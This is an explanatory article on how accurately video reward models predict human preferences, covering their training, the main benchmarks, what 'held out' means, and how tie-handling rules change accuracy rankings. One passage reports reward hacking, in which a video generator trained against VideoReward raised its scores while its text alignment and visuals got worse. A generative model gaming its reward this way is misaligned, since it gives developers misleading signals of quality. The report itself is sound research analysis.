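# How Accurately Video Reward Models Predict Human Preferences, and What Happens with Newer Video Generators

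## Video reward models and the preference pairs that test them

A video reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a text prompt and one or two generated video clips, and outputs a score or a choice meant to match human preference. Developers use it in place of human raters when they train or test a video generator, a model that makes video from a text prompt or an image. The usual measure of a reward model's quality is accuracy, the share of clip pairs on which it picks the clip that people picked.

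Many generators start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. Because the noise differs each time, one prompt can yield any number of clips, and some will have jerky motion or distorted bodies, or lack something the prompt asked for. People can tell good clips from bad ones, but slowly. Rating 33,600 clips for *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early video reward model, took 20 hired raters about four weeks. Training a generator can require far more ratings. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) drew on 12,303 prompts and generated eight clips for each prompt it used, so a single pass through the prompts would mean scoring more than 98,000 clips.

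### What a reward model does for a generator

In the simplest use of a reward model, a generator makes several clips for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the top one. VideoScore gives a clip five scores, for visual quality, temporal consistency, amount of motion, match to the text and factual consistency. VideoScore used the average of these scores to choose the best of five clips for each of 700 prompts. On EvalCrafter, a separate set of video metrics, the chosen clips beat randomly picked ones for seven of eight generators. HotShot-XL gained the most, rising from 53.7 to 61.2, while AnimateDiff fell from 62.2 to 61.9.

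Reward models also filter or weight training data. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *LiFT*, built a model that labels a clip Good, Normal or Bad on three aspects and gives a reason for each label. In one experiment they fine-tuned a generator on real video and only those synthetic clips that the model had labelled Good on all three aspects. In another they kept every synthetic clip but gave the better ones more weight.

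In preference training, the reward model's output is used to update the generator. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) introduced UnifiedReward in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*. It covers images as well as video and can score one clip or compare two. They had a generator make ten candidates per prompt, used UnifiedReward to select a winner and a loser, and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the generator more likely to produce clips like the winner and less likely to produce ones like the loser. The other common method is reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes a group of clips and training favours those that score well relative to the rest.

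A reward model's errors do more damage in preference training, where the generator learns them, than in ranking, where an error means one user misses a good clip. As Li and colleagues put it, a generator "improves only along the properties its reward model perceives". They cut clips into six segments, shuffled the segments, and asked human raters and reward models whether the original or the shuffled version was better. The human raters picked the original in all 45 pairs they judged. The best of nine reward models picked it 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A generator trained against such a model gets little training signal to keep events in the right order.

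Training with a reward model can also make a generator worse. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced VideoReward, which scores a clip separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, and used it to train a generator. With one version of DPO, VideoReward scored the trained generator's clips above the original's in 88% of comparisons on visual quality and 91% on motion quality, but only 28% on text alignment. They also saw visual artefacts, and they call the problem reward hacking, meaning that the generator's scores rise without its quality improving. Changing the penalty that keeps the generator close to its starting point removed the problem, so the training method was partly at fault. They still warn that VideoReward may keep giving high scores to clips that people find markedly worse.

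The choice of reward model seems to affect how people judge the trained generator's outputs. Li and colleagues trained the same generator three times, each time with a different reward model, and had people compare the outputs. The three versions won 55.4%, 51.2% and 43.3% of their comparisons. Repeated judgments of the same pair agreed only 59% of the time, so the ranking is approximate.

### One pair, from prompt to verdict

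*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the example prompt "A child is eating pizza". Two generators might each make a clip from this prompt, with the child chewing naturally in clip A and the slice changing shape between bites in clip B.

Raters then watch both clips. *WorldReward* (2026), a study of reward models for camera-controlled video, uses a typical protocol. Three annotators judge each pair independently, in random order and without knowing which generator made which clip, and the majority decides. Liu and colleagues also used three annotators, but sent disagreements to a further reviewer. The final label is "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". The two clips and their label form a preference pair, which is called a decided pair if the label is not a tie.

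The reward model then scores each clip without access to the label. It might output 1.2 for the prompt and clip A, and 0.4 for the prompt and clip B. It processes only some of the frames; VideoReward, for example, samples two per second, or about ten for a five-second clip. The clip with the higher score counts as the model's choice, so the model is correct on this pair if the raters chose A and wrong if they chose B. Accuracy is the fraction of pairs in the test set that the model gets right. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026), for instance, reports how often the model's order matches the annotators' consensus on 600 pairs of clips of people in motion.

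A model that gives several scores must combine them to predict overall preference. VideoScore's developers average its five scores, and VideoReward's developers put its three scores on a common scale before averaging them.

"Correct" here means only that the model agrees with the raters, and raters differ. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected users' choices between two images generated from their own prompts, and trained an image reward model, PickScore, on them. Other people then tried to guess the users' choices. On a measure that gives half credit when only the prediction or only the user's choice is a tie, these people scored 68.0, PickScore 70.5 and random guessing 56.8. The guessers did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Neither a person nor a model can realistically be expected to score 100% on labels of this kind.

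### Scoring one clip or comparing two

*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) separates pointwise models, which score a single output, from pairwise models, which compare several candidates. VideoScore, LiFT, VisionReward, VideoReward and PickScore are pointwise, so whoever runs the test scores each clip separately and compares the scores. A pairwise model takes both clips in one call and returns a choice. UnifiedReward can work either way.

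Pointwise scoring takes fewer model calls when there are many candidates. Scoring ten clips takes ten calls, while comparing every pair takes 45. The scores also always put the clips in a consistent order, whereas a pairwise judge can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But a pairwise judge receives both clips together, which may help when the difference is small. Wang and colleagues combined the two methods to select UnifiedReward's training pairs. They split ten candidates into five pairs and had the model choose a winner in each, then scored all ten clips and kept the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser. In a test with an image generator, this combination gave better results than either method alone on three image metrics, although those metrics are themselves reward models.

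Pointwise models compute their scores in different ways. VisionReward answers 64 yes/no questions about a clip, such as whether the movement is smooth, and adds up a learned weight for every "yes". VideoScore2 (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to VideoScore, writes out its reasoning before rating visual quality, text alignment and physical plausibility from 1 to 5. PickScore is an image model, so it scores the frames of a video separately and doesn't take their order into account.

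Researchers also prompt general vision-language models to rate clips. These models answer questions about images or video and have had no special training as video reward models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B on 8,000 pairs, most of which they had made by altering a single property of a clip. Among eleven models, GPT-4.1 came second with an average of 70.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B came fourth with 69.3%. VideoReward came first with 73.3%.

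How finely a model divides its scale also affects how often it gives two clips the same score. Over the 15,047 clips in that test, VideoReward and PickScore each produced about 15,000 different scores, so they hardly ever tied. LiFT produced ten, the most it can, because its overall score averages three labels that each have only three possible values. It gave its top score to 40% of clips and tied on 61% of pairs. VideoScore2 tied on 27% and VisionReward on 21%.

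Whole-number scores can work well for rating single clips but are often too coarse to separate two clips made from the same prompt. He et al. trained two versions of VideoScore on the same data from the same base model. One gave each aspect a whole number from 1 to 4, and the other gave continuous values. Against human ratings of single clips, the whole-number version had an average correlation of 77.1 (out of 100) and the continuous version 75.7. But on GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of people's choices between two clips, the whole-number version scored 59.0% and the continuous version 78.5%.

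Models that answer in digits can partly avoid ties by using a weighted average. A language model assigns a probability to every digit it might write, and averaging the digits weighted by those probabilities gives a finer score. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL tied on about half of a sample of pairs when they used the digit it wrote, but on fewer than 1% when they used the weighted average.

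### The Bradley–Terry model

Many reward models learn from preference pairs through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

With the pizza clips' scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the exponent is −0.8 and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the probability that raters choose A is 1/1.45, or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen clip. Here that is 0.37 if the raters chose A and 1.17 if they chose B, so training adjusts the scores more when raters choose the clip the model rated less likely.

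Several of the models above are based on the same formula. PickScore's training objective reduces to it when there are two images and a clear winner, and Xu and colleagues used it to fit the weights on VisionReward's 64 answers. VideoReward uses an extension that adds a probability for ties. VideoScore learns to reproduce the ratings that people gave to single clips. Liu and colleagues could compare the two approaches directly because their annotators had both rated single clips and chosen between pairs. On the pairs in their own benchmark that weren't ties, the model trained on choices reached 72.6% overall accuracy and the one trained on ratings reached 70.2%. Their explanation is that annotators can often see a difference between two clips that they rated the same.

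The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both pizza scores leaves the probability at 69%, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and scores from different reward models are not comparable. Pairwise accuracy uses even less information, because it depends only on which score is higher. A gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 0.8. Doubling every score would raise the model's predicted probability for clip A from 69% to 83% without changing its accuracy. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether the gaps are the right size, which can matter when a training method uses the scores themselves and not just their order.

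Reward models also stay in use for a long time by the standards of this field. VideoReward was trained on clips from 12 generators dating from June 2023 to September 2024. *RewardVerse* (2026) still compared a new reward model with it, as well as with UnifiedReward, VisionReward and both generations of VideoScore. Readers therefore need to know what an accuracy figure for any of these models measures, and whether it holds for clips from generators that were not in the model's training data.

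## What "held out" means in the main benchmarks

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out data, which its developers did not use for training. How much this data differs from the training data varies. In the easiest case, the clips are new, but the generators and raters are the same as in training. In the hardest case, the clips come from generators that appeared after training ended, and different people judged them by different rules.

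### Four degrees of "held out"

A test set has new pairs if none of its pairs appeared in training. This is a weak condition, because one clip can belong to many pairs. If clip A beats clip B in one training pair and B beats clip C in another, A against C is a new pair, but the model has already learned that A ranks high and C ranks low. Several pairs can share a clip in IsoVRBench, so Li and colleagues split their data by prompt. Splitting it by pair could have put the same clip in both the training and test sets.

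A test set has new prompts if none of its prompts appeared in training. Its clips are then also new, because each clip belongs to one prompt. Liu and colleagues set aside 13,000 pairs with new prompts to validate VideoReward, but these pairs came from the same 12 generators as the training data and were labeled through the same annotation process.

The labels can also come from new raters or follow a new rule. Liu and colleagues trained their annotators with written guidelines, under which a nearly still clip should lose marks for motion quality. A visitor to a voting website who has never read those guidelines might prefer a clean, nearly still clip to a lively one with a few glitches. A model that has learned the annotators' rule could predict the wrong preference, even if both clips resembled its training data.

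A test set has new generators if none of the generators that made its clips contributed to the training data. New versions are harder to classify because their clips may look similar to the old version's, as with Kling 1.5 and Kling 1.0. A new version is therefore probably a smaller change than a new product.

A test can meet some of these conditions and fail others. VideoReward's validation set has new pairs and prompts but familiar generators and labelling rules. Running VideoReward's training prompts through a newer generator would produce a test with a new generator but familiar prompts. Li and colleagues trained two reward models on pairs they built in the same eight ways as the pairs in IsoVRBench. The benchmark's prompts were new to these models but its types of pair were familiar, and the models scored about 23 points higher than VideoReward.

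### The benchmarks and their sizes

Four of the main benchmarks consist of preference pairs. GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-RewardBench record people's direct choices between two clips. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) derived the choices in WorldRewardBench from ratings of single clips. Li and colleagues made each IsoVRBench pair by taking a clip and creating a counterpart meant to be worse, so the pairs have no individual human labels.

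| Benchmark | Released | Pairs | Decided pairs | Prompts | Generators | Clip length | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | June 2024 | 1,891 | 1,270 | 508 | 10 | 2–2.5 s | Overall |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | January 2025 | 26,457 | 20,997 | 420 | 12 | 4–6 s | Visual quality, motion quality, text alignment, overall |
| WorldRewardBench | May 2026 | 5,969 | 5,410 | 130 | 11 | Up to 12 s | Overall, from three ratings |
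| IsoVRBench | October 2026 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,129 | 3 | 5 s | One dimension or overall, set by construction |

For the first two benchmarks, the decided pairs are those with a winner on overall preference, as Li and colleagues count them.

GenAI-Bench takes its labels from GenAI-Arena, a public website where visitors vote on the outputs of different generators. Most of its clips are around 320 by 512 pixels. Liu and colleagues use it to represent generators from before Sora, which OpenAI announced in February 2024, although they list three or four more recent open-source generators among its ten. The benchmark has 3,784 clips for 1,891 pairs, so almost every clip appears only once.

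GenAI-Bench is further from some reward models' training data than from others'. VideoScore was trained mostly on clips from the same period as the benchmark's, while Liu and colleagues describe VideoReward's training data as disjoint from the benchmark. The benchmark's clips looked and moved so differently from VideoReward's training clips that Liu and colleagues changed the overall score for GenAI-Bench to use only text alignment, leaving out visual and motion quality. VideoReward was therefore not trained on the benchmark's labels, but its developers chose a scoring rule with the benchmark in mind.

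VideoGen-RewardBench uses clips from VideoGen-Eval, a collection that another research group published without preference labels. The clips came from nine closed-source and three open-source generators. Liu and colleagues paired the clips and hired annotators to judge each pair on visual quality, motion quality, text alignment and overall quality. In the example on the dataset card, Kling 1.5's clip of a metal ball rolling on a tabletop was preferred to MiniMax's on all four.

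VideoGen-RewardBench compares nearly every possible pair of clips made from the same prompt. Twelve generators can form 66 pairs per prompt, or 27,720 over 420 prompts, and the benchmark has 26,457 pairs, 95% of that total. Each of its 4,923 clips appears in about 11 pairs on average, so a reward model that greatly overrates one clip can get several pairs wrong. The benchmark therefore provides less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

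### Test sets split from training data

Some developers instead set aside part of a dataset for testing and train on the rest. MJ-Bench-Video, released in February 2025, has labels for overall preference, five broad aspects of a clip and up to 28 finer ones. In *VR-Thinker*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a reward model that can retrieve more frames while it reasons about a pair. They trained it on 182,000 pairs from VideoReward's training set, 8,700 from the training part of MJ-Bench-Video and 2,600 from a third dataset. They acknowledge that the training and test parts of MJ-Bench-Video may overlap in distribution, because its makers split one dataset at random. A random split ensures that the test pairs are new, but not that they come from new generators or were labelled under new rules.

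To measure how much the overlap helped, they retrained the model without any MJ-Bench-Video data. Its accuracy on decided test pairs fell only from 75.6% to 75.1%, so training on the same dataset made little difference for a model with so much other training data.

The small size of the test set may be a bigger problem. Li and colleagues tested on only 116 decided pairs from MJ-Bench-Video. They report 69.0% accuracy for one of their models and 66.4% for VideoReward, a difference of three pairs (80 correct against 77) that could easily be due to chance.

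VideoScore2 (2025) also uses a test set split from the data collected for the model, and calls it in-domain. People rated single clips on the same three dimensions and five-point scale that the model uses. Accuracy means giving a clip the same rating as the raters did. Guessing among five ratings would not give 50%, so this figure is not comparable with accuracy on pairs.

### WorldRewardBench

WorldRewardBench has the newest generators of the four benchmarks, including Seedance 2.0, Veo 3.1-Fast, Kling, Wan 2.6 and Sora 2. Its count of 11 generators includes Sora 2 twice, for 8-second and 12-second clips. The other five are open-source models.

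Its tasks also differ from those in the older benchmarks. Each generator receives an opening image as well as a text prompt, and has to show what happens next. In one task, a person quickly pulls a tablecloth away, and a clip of this can look realistic but show the wrong outcome.

Fifteen trained annotators rated clips from 1 to 5 on reasoning quality, temporal consistency and visual aesthetics. Reasoning quality means whether the clip shows the right change. At least two people rated every clip, and Wu and colleagues sent clips with large disagreements to more annotators. They then averaged the ratings on each dimension and combined them:

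Score = 0.4 × reasoning + 0.3 × consistency + 0.3 × aesthetics

The clip with the higher score wins the pair, and a gap of less than 0.1 counts as a tie. Annotators saw eight clips on a screen, without the generators' names, but were never asked to choose between two clips. The formula sometimes picks a winner that annotators might not have chosen if asked directly. A clip rated 4 on the task and 3 on both consistency and aesthetics scores 3.4, while one rated 2 on the task and 5 on the other two scores 3.8. The second clip wins although it mostly fails the task, because consistency and aesthetics together have 60% of the weight.

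Wu and colleagues also removed many easy pairs. They kept every pair with a score gap of up to 1.5, but only 35% of those with a gap between 2 and 3 and 15% of those with a larger gap, which cut the set from 7,295 pairs to 5,969. For a model such as VideoReward, WorldRewardBench has new generators, a new kind of task, a new labelling rule and a deliberately harder mix of pairs, so a lower accuracy on it than on an older benchmark would not by itself show that the generators were the cause.

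### IsoVRBench

In an ordinary preference pair, the two clips differ in many ways. A reward model may choose the same clip as the raters but for a different reason, such as its sharper image when the raters chose it for its smoother motion. Li and colleagues designed IsoVRBench to separate such properties. The first clip in each pair, called the anchor, comes from the open-source generator Wan2.2-T2V-A14B. They make the second clip through one of eight interventions and always count the anchor as the better clip. There are 1,000 pairs for each intervention.

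| Intervention | How the second clip differs from the anchor | What the label covers | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | The same frames, cut into six segments and reordered | Motion | 100% |
| Frame Hold | 8 to 12 frames kept, each repeated until the next | Motion | 93% |
| Motion Re-gen | 8 or 12 frames kept, with new motion generated between them | Motion | 100% |
| Attribute Edit | Made after changing or removing one attribute in the prompt | Text alignment | 98% |
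| Reduced Steps | Made with 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 84% |
| Aligned Weak Gen | A smaller generator continues from the anchor's first frame | Overall | 98% |
| Weak Gen (5B) | A smaller generator makes a clip from the same prompt | Overall | 98% |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | A still smaller generator makes a clip from the same prompt | Overall | 100% |

Temporal Shuffle uses the 1,000 anchors with the most motion, because people can't see a change of order in a clip where little moves. For Attribute Edit, the reward model scores both clips against the original prompt, so the clip from the edited prompt should match that prompt less well.

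The last three interventions can change several properties at once, because a weaker generator can make a clip less sharp, its motion less natural and its match to the prompt worse. Li and colleagues included these pairs because they resemble the comparisons in older benchmarks. The claim that only one property changes therefore applies to the other five interventions, or 5,000 of the 8,000 pairs.

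Li and colleagues showed raters 45 pairs from each intervention to check that people could see the differences and preferred the anchors. The raters saw the pairs in random order, could call a tie, and judged visual quality, motion and text alignment separately. For the last three interventions, the researchers combined the three judgments into an overall preference. The raters agreed with the intended label on 347 of the 360 pairs. They also called a tie on all 64 control pairs, which showed the same clip twice.

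This is good evidence that the labels are right on average, but 45 pairs is under 5% of each intervention's total. Agreement was lowest for Reduced Steps, at 38 of 45 pairs. If that rate holds for all Reduced Steps pairs, people would not have preferred the anchor's visual quality in roughly one in six of them, and a reward model that matched people perfectly would score about 84% on them.

Li and colleagues also checked whether Motion Re-gen changed only the motion. When raters judged the visual quality of whole clips, they preferred the anchor in 17 of the 20 pairs on which they had a preference. When they judged single frames from 17 of those pairs, they never preferred the anchor, so the motion had apparently affected their judgment of the whole clips. In a larger check, raters compared one frame from each clip, taken where the two clips differed most. They rated 41 of 45 frame pairs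 equal, and the other four split three to one. Motion Re-gen's individual frames were thus about as good as the anchor's.

IsoVRBench is the newest of the four benchmarks, but its three generators all belong to the Wan 2.1 and 2.2 series. WorldRewardBench, released five months earlier, includes the newer Wan 2.6. IsoVRBench's pairs are still new to older reward models such as VideoReward, whose training data has no Wan clips. The benchmark's method doesn't need a label for each pair, so researchers can repeat it with a newer generator.

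### Similar names

A second benchmark called GenAI-Bench also appeared in June 2024. It tests how well image and video generators follow compositional prompts, which combine several objects, attributes and relations. Li and colleagues cite this second benchmark, but their count of ten generators matches the benchmark built from GenAI-Arena.

VideoRewardBench, which is easy to confuse with VideoGen-RewardBench, tests whether a model can judge text answers to questions about videos. It has no preference pairs of generated clips, so its scores don't measure how well a model predicts which generated clip people will prefer.

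### Is VideoGen-RewardBench out-of-distribution?

Researchers disagree about how much VideoGen-RewardBench differs from VideoReward's training data. A test is out-of-distribution if its data differs in kind from the training data, not just in the particular examples. This also matters for VR-Thinker, which learned mainly from the same training set.

Wang and colleagues call the benchmark a "clear OOD setting" (out-of-distribution) for VR-Thinker. They say that the training set, VideoGen-Reward, and the benchmark have similar names but separate origins. The training clips were generated from 16,000 prompts that Liu and colleagues had collected themselves. The test clips came from VideoGen-Eval and, according to Wang and colleagues, were made by different generators with different sampling settings. Jie Liu is a lead author of both the VideoReward and VR-Thinker papers, so this account comes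 from someone who helped build the two sets.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, call VideoGen-RewardBench "the data VideoReward was trained on" in an appendix, and they say that VideoReward saw the benchmark's generators in training. They worry that a reward model could learn which generators usually win and then recognise those generators in the test. This would help a model score well on VideoGen-RewardBench, where Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins only 16.8%.

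Liu and colleagues' own description contradicts the statement about training data. They built the training set and the benchmark from different clips, and used the benchmark only for evaluation. They also list the training generators:

- Before Sora: Gen-2, SVD, Pika 1.0, Vega, PixVerse v1 and HiDream.
- After Sora: Dreamina, Luma, Gen-3, Kling 1.0, PixVerse v2 and Kling 1.5.

Kling 1.5 is on the training list and in the benchmark, so Wang and colleagues are wrong if they mean that all the generators are different. But MiniMax, EasyAnimate v4 and CogVideo are in the benchmark and not on the training list, so Li and colleagues are wrong that VideoReward was trained on videos from all the benchmark's generators. This error weakens one of their arguments about generator recognition, which counts CogVideo among the generators VideoReward was trained on.

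The lists also show that at least six of VideoGen-RewardBench's 12 generators must be new, if each version counts separately. The benchmark has no generators from before Sora, so only the six later ones on the training list can recur. If all six did, 15 of the 66 possible pairings would be between two familiar generators, 36 between a familiar one and a new one, and 15 between two new ones. Since the benchmark includes nearly every pairing for each prompt, at least about three-quarters of its pairs should involve a new generator.

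The familiar generators could still affect accuracy a great deal. The six later generators supplied 82% of the clips in VideoReward's training pairs, counting a clip each time it appears. In a pair such as Kling 1.5 against MiniMax, a model might choose correctly just by recognising Kling 1.5 as a frequent winner. The dataset card names the generator of every clip, so researchers could measure this effect by computing accuracy separately for pairs with two, one or no familiar generators.

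For VideoReward and VR-Thinker, VideoGen-RewardBench has new pairs, prompts from a separate source, and a mixture of familiar and new generators. The labelling rules are mostly familiar, because Liu and colleagues used the same guidelines for the training set and the benchmark, adding only an overall judgment to the latter. Wang and colleagues are right that the clips have a separate origin, and Li and colleagues are right that recognising a generator could help. The benchmark is a more demanding test for VideoScore, which was trained mostly on clips from older generators, with ratings on a different set of dimensions. The VideoReward and VR-Thinker papers both compare VideoScore directly with their own model on this benchmark, but part of VideoScore's disadvantage may come from less familiar test data.

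## Accuracy when tied pairs are left out

Most published accuracy figures cover only the pairs on which raters chose a winner. Liu and colleagues call this ties-excluded accuracy and measure it as the share of these pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the clip people preferred. For overall preference, leaving out ties removes about a fifth of the pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench and a third of those in GenAI-Bench.

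Even after pairs that people rated as ties are removed, a reward model may give both clips in a pair the same score. Some models almost never do this, but others do it on most pairs, so the rule for counting these model ties can change an accuracy figure by tens of percentage points.

### Three rules for a model tie

Suppose a model is right on 45 of 100 decided pairs, wrong on 15 and tied on 40. Its accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats the 40 ties.

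| Rule for model ties | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count each tie as wrong | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Drop the tied pairs | 45 / (45 + 15) | 75% |
| Flip a coin for each tie | (45 + 20) / 100, on average | 65% |

Li and colleagues count ties as wrong in their main IsoVRBench results and report results without ties in an appendix. Liu and colleagues choose a winner at random whenever LiFT produces a tie.

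The rules also change what a guessing model would score. If a coin flip decides the model's ties, guessing gives 50% however often the model ties. If ties count as wrong, a model that ties on 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest gets 30%, so comparing its score with 50% is misleading.

Breaking ties by coin flip adds random error, which matters in small test sets. With ties on 40% of the 116 decided pairs that Li and colleagues used from MJ-Bench-Video, the measured accuracy would typically vary by about three percentage points from one set of flips to the next. Giving half a point for each tie produces the same average without the randomness.

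Dropping ties instead of counting them as wrong barely changes the accuracy of models that rarely tie. The increase can't exceed the tie rate, so a model that ties on 2% of pairs can gain at most two percentage points.

### How the rule changes a ranking

Li and colleagues used two of these rules to score nine reward models on IsoVRBench, where every pair has an intended winner. The figures below are averages over the benchmark's eight types of pair.

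| Model | Pairs tied | Ties counted as wrong | Rank | Ties dropped | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% | 1 | 73.6% | 1 |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% | 2 | 69.7% | 5 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4% | 3 | 69.8% | 4 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1% | 4 | 69.5% | 6 |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% | 5 | 70.3% | 3 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% | 6 | 67.5% | 7 |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% | 7 | 71.3% | 2 |
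| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% | 8 | 64.8% | 8 |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% | 9 | 50.7% | 9 |

VisionReward rises from seventh to second when its ties are dropped. PickScore falls from second to fifth, although its score stays the same, because three other models overtake it. If ties earned half credit, VisionReward would score about 68.6%, and only about one point would separate second place from sixth. The order of these models is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

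VisionReward's ties are also concentrated in certain types of pair. Its scores under the two rules imply that it tied on about 42% of the pairs with shuffled frames and 44% of those with stuttering motion, but only about 3% of those in which a smaller generator made the second clip from the same prompt. Leaving out ties therefore removes many of the pairs that are hardest for VisionReward, so it is tested on an easier set than PickScore is.

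Counting ties as wrong can mislead in the other direction. On shuffled clips, VisionReward's accuracy is 27.7% under this rule, which looks as if it usually scores the shuffled version higher. When ties are left out, its accuracy is 47.4%, close to chance. Li and colleagues report that six of the nine reward models are at or below chance on these pairs, but only four are below 50% once ties are left out. Their broader finding that reward models largely miss frame order holds under either rule.

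### Where ties come from

Ties come mainly from coarse scoring, such as LiFT's ten possible scores, but also from the similarity of the clips. If LiFT's scores had been shuffled randomly among the clips, it would have tied on 25.8% of pairs. It actually tied on 61.3%, because the two clips in a pair share a prompt and most of their content. Its tie rate could be lower on benchmarks that compare clips from unrelated generators.

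*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides reward models into discriminative models, which calculate a score directly from a network's internal features, and generative models, which write the score as text. VideoReward is discriminative and rarely ties. LiFT and VideoScore2 are generative, and a model that writes a whole number from 1 to 5 has only five possible scores for each quality dimension. The paper's model, DeScore, first writes its reasoning, and a separate component then calculates a continuous score from the video, the prompt and that reasoning. This design was meant to make training more stable, but it should also make ties rare.

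A generative model can give finer scores without retraining if the evaluator replaces the printed digit with the expected digit, the probability-weighted average described earlier. If P(d) is the model's probability of writing the digit d, then:

expected digit = Σ d × P(d)

For example, a model might give clip A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and give clip B an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8. It would most likely print 7 for both, but the expected digit is 7.4 for A and 7.2 for B, so A ranks higher.

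In Li and colleagues' tests, expected digits nearly eliminated Qwen3-VL's ties and cut GPT-4.1's from between 17% and 20% of 60 pairs to under 1%. Asking Qwen3-VL to print a score with two decimal places instead didn't help. The model used only nine different values and still tied on 54% of pairs.

The additional decisions can be accurate. In one experiment in *RewardVerse*, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored both clips in 240 pairs. Its printed scores differed on only 58 pairs and were right on 54 of them, or 93.1%. Its expected scores differed on 239 pairs and were right on 190, or 79.5%. The printed scores are therefore almost 14 points more accurate if ties are dropped. If ties count as wrong, the printed scores' accuracy is 22.5% and the expected scores' is 79.2%. The expected scores must have been right on at least 132 of the 182 pairs on which the printed scores tied, so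 printing the score discarded useful information about most of those pairs.

Some methods of making scores finer can change their order. VideoScore2 multiplies the most likely rating by its probability. A clip with a 60% chance of a 4 therefore scores 2.4, while a clip with a 90% chance of a 3 scores 2.7 and ranks higher despite its lower printed rating. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by probability, would favour the first clip by 3.6 to 3.1 if 3 and 4 were the only possible ratings for both clips.

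The formula from He and colleagues still raised accuracy from 30.2% to 50.6% on T2VQA-DB, where they derived pairs from people's ratings of single clips, but only from 51.2% to 51.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench. Both comparisons include pairs tied in the human data.

### Conflicting figures for UnifiedReward and VideoScore2

Published results for the same model on VideoGen-RewardBench can differ by 20 points. *MSRL* (2026), a study of how to train generative reward models, lists UnifiedReward at 79.3%, while He and colleagues report 58.8%. The table shows accuracy from several papers with tied pairs left out, although it is unclear how *MSRL* handled ties.

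| Model | Source | Overall | Visual quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | He and colleagues | 58.8% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| UnifiedReward | *RewardVerse* | – | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| UnifiedReward, 7B | *MSRL* | 79.3% | – | – |
| UnifiedReward-2.0, 8B | Li and colleagues | 77.5% | – | – |
| VideoScore2 | He and colleagues | 63.7% | 63.1% | 60.6% |
| VideoScore2 | *RewardVerse* | – | 63.0% | 49.7% |
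| VideoScore2 | Li and colleagues | 67.7% | – | – |
| VideoReward | Liu and colleagues | 73.6% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| VideoReward | He and colleagues | 73.7% | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| VideoReward | Li and colleagues | 73.2% | – | – |

*MSRL* gives only one figure for this benchmark, probably for overall preference. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced a version of UnifiedReward that reasons before it answers, used the overall labels.

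VideoReward's overall figures differ by only half a point, so most of the disagreement must come from something specific to the other two models or to how researchers used them. VideoReward outputs continuous scores, while He and colleagues used UnifiedReward's whole-number ratings from 1 to 5.

He and colleagues seem to have counted model ties as wrong. AIGVE-MACS, another model in their results that gives whole-number ratings, scores only 11.7% on text alignment. Without many ties, it would have to prefer the worse clip almost nine times out of ten. Ties probably also explain UnifiedReward's 39.4% on visual quality. In He and colleagues' separate test of single clips, its visual ratings had a correlation of 58.6 (out of 100) with people's, the second highest of the models tested, so it's unlikely to favour worse-looking clips.

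Their results also allow a rough estimate of how often UnifiedReward tied. UnifiedReward was right on 53.3% of all pairs when a tie counted as a possible answer. People preferred one video in about 79% of the pairs, and UnifiedReward was right on 58.8% of those, which contributes 46.7 points. The other 6.6 points must come from the 21% that people called ties, so UnifiedReward must have tied on about a third of them. If it also tied on a quarter of the pairs where people had a preference, leaving out those ties would raise its accuracy from 58.8% to 78.4%, between the figures in *MSRL* and Li and colleagues' paper.

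Ties are thus common enough to explain the whole gap, but they may not be the only cause. Li and colleagues tested a later version, which tied on only 2% of IsoVRBench pairs. If it tied as rarely on VideoGen-RewardBench, dropping ties added little to its 77.5% accuracy. The improvement would then have to come from finer scores or a better model.

UnifiedReward can also compare two clips directly. Wang and colleagues trained it for this on answers that say one clip is better, so a tie isn't one of the usual answers. Its accuracy could therefore be much higher in pairwise use than with whole-number ratings when ties count as wrong. But pairwise answers can depend on which clip comes first. In *RewardVerse*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its choice on 79% of 48 pairs when the clips swapped places. UnifiedReward may be more consistent because it was trained for the task, but an evaluator should still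 test both orders.

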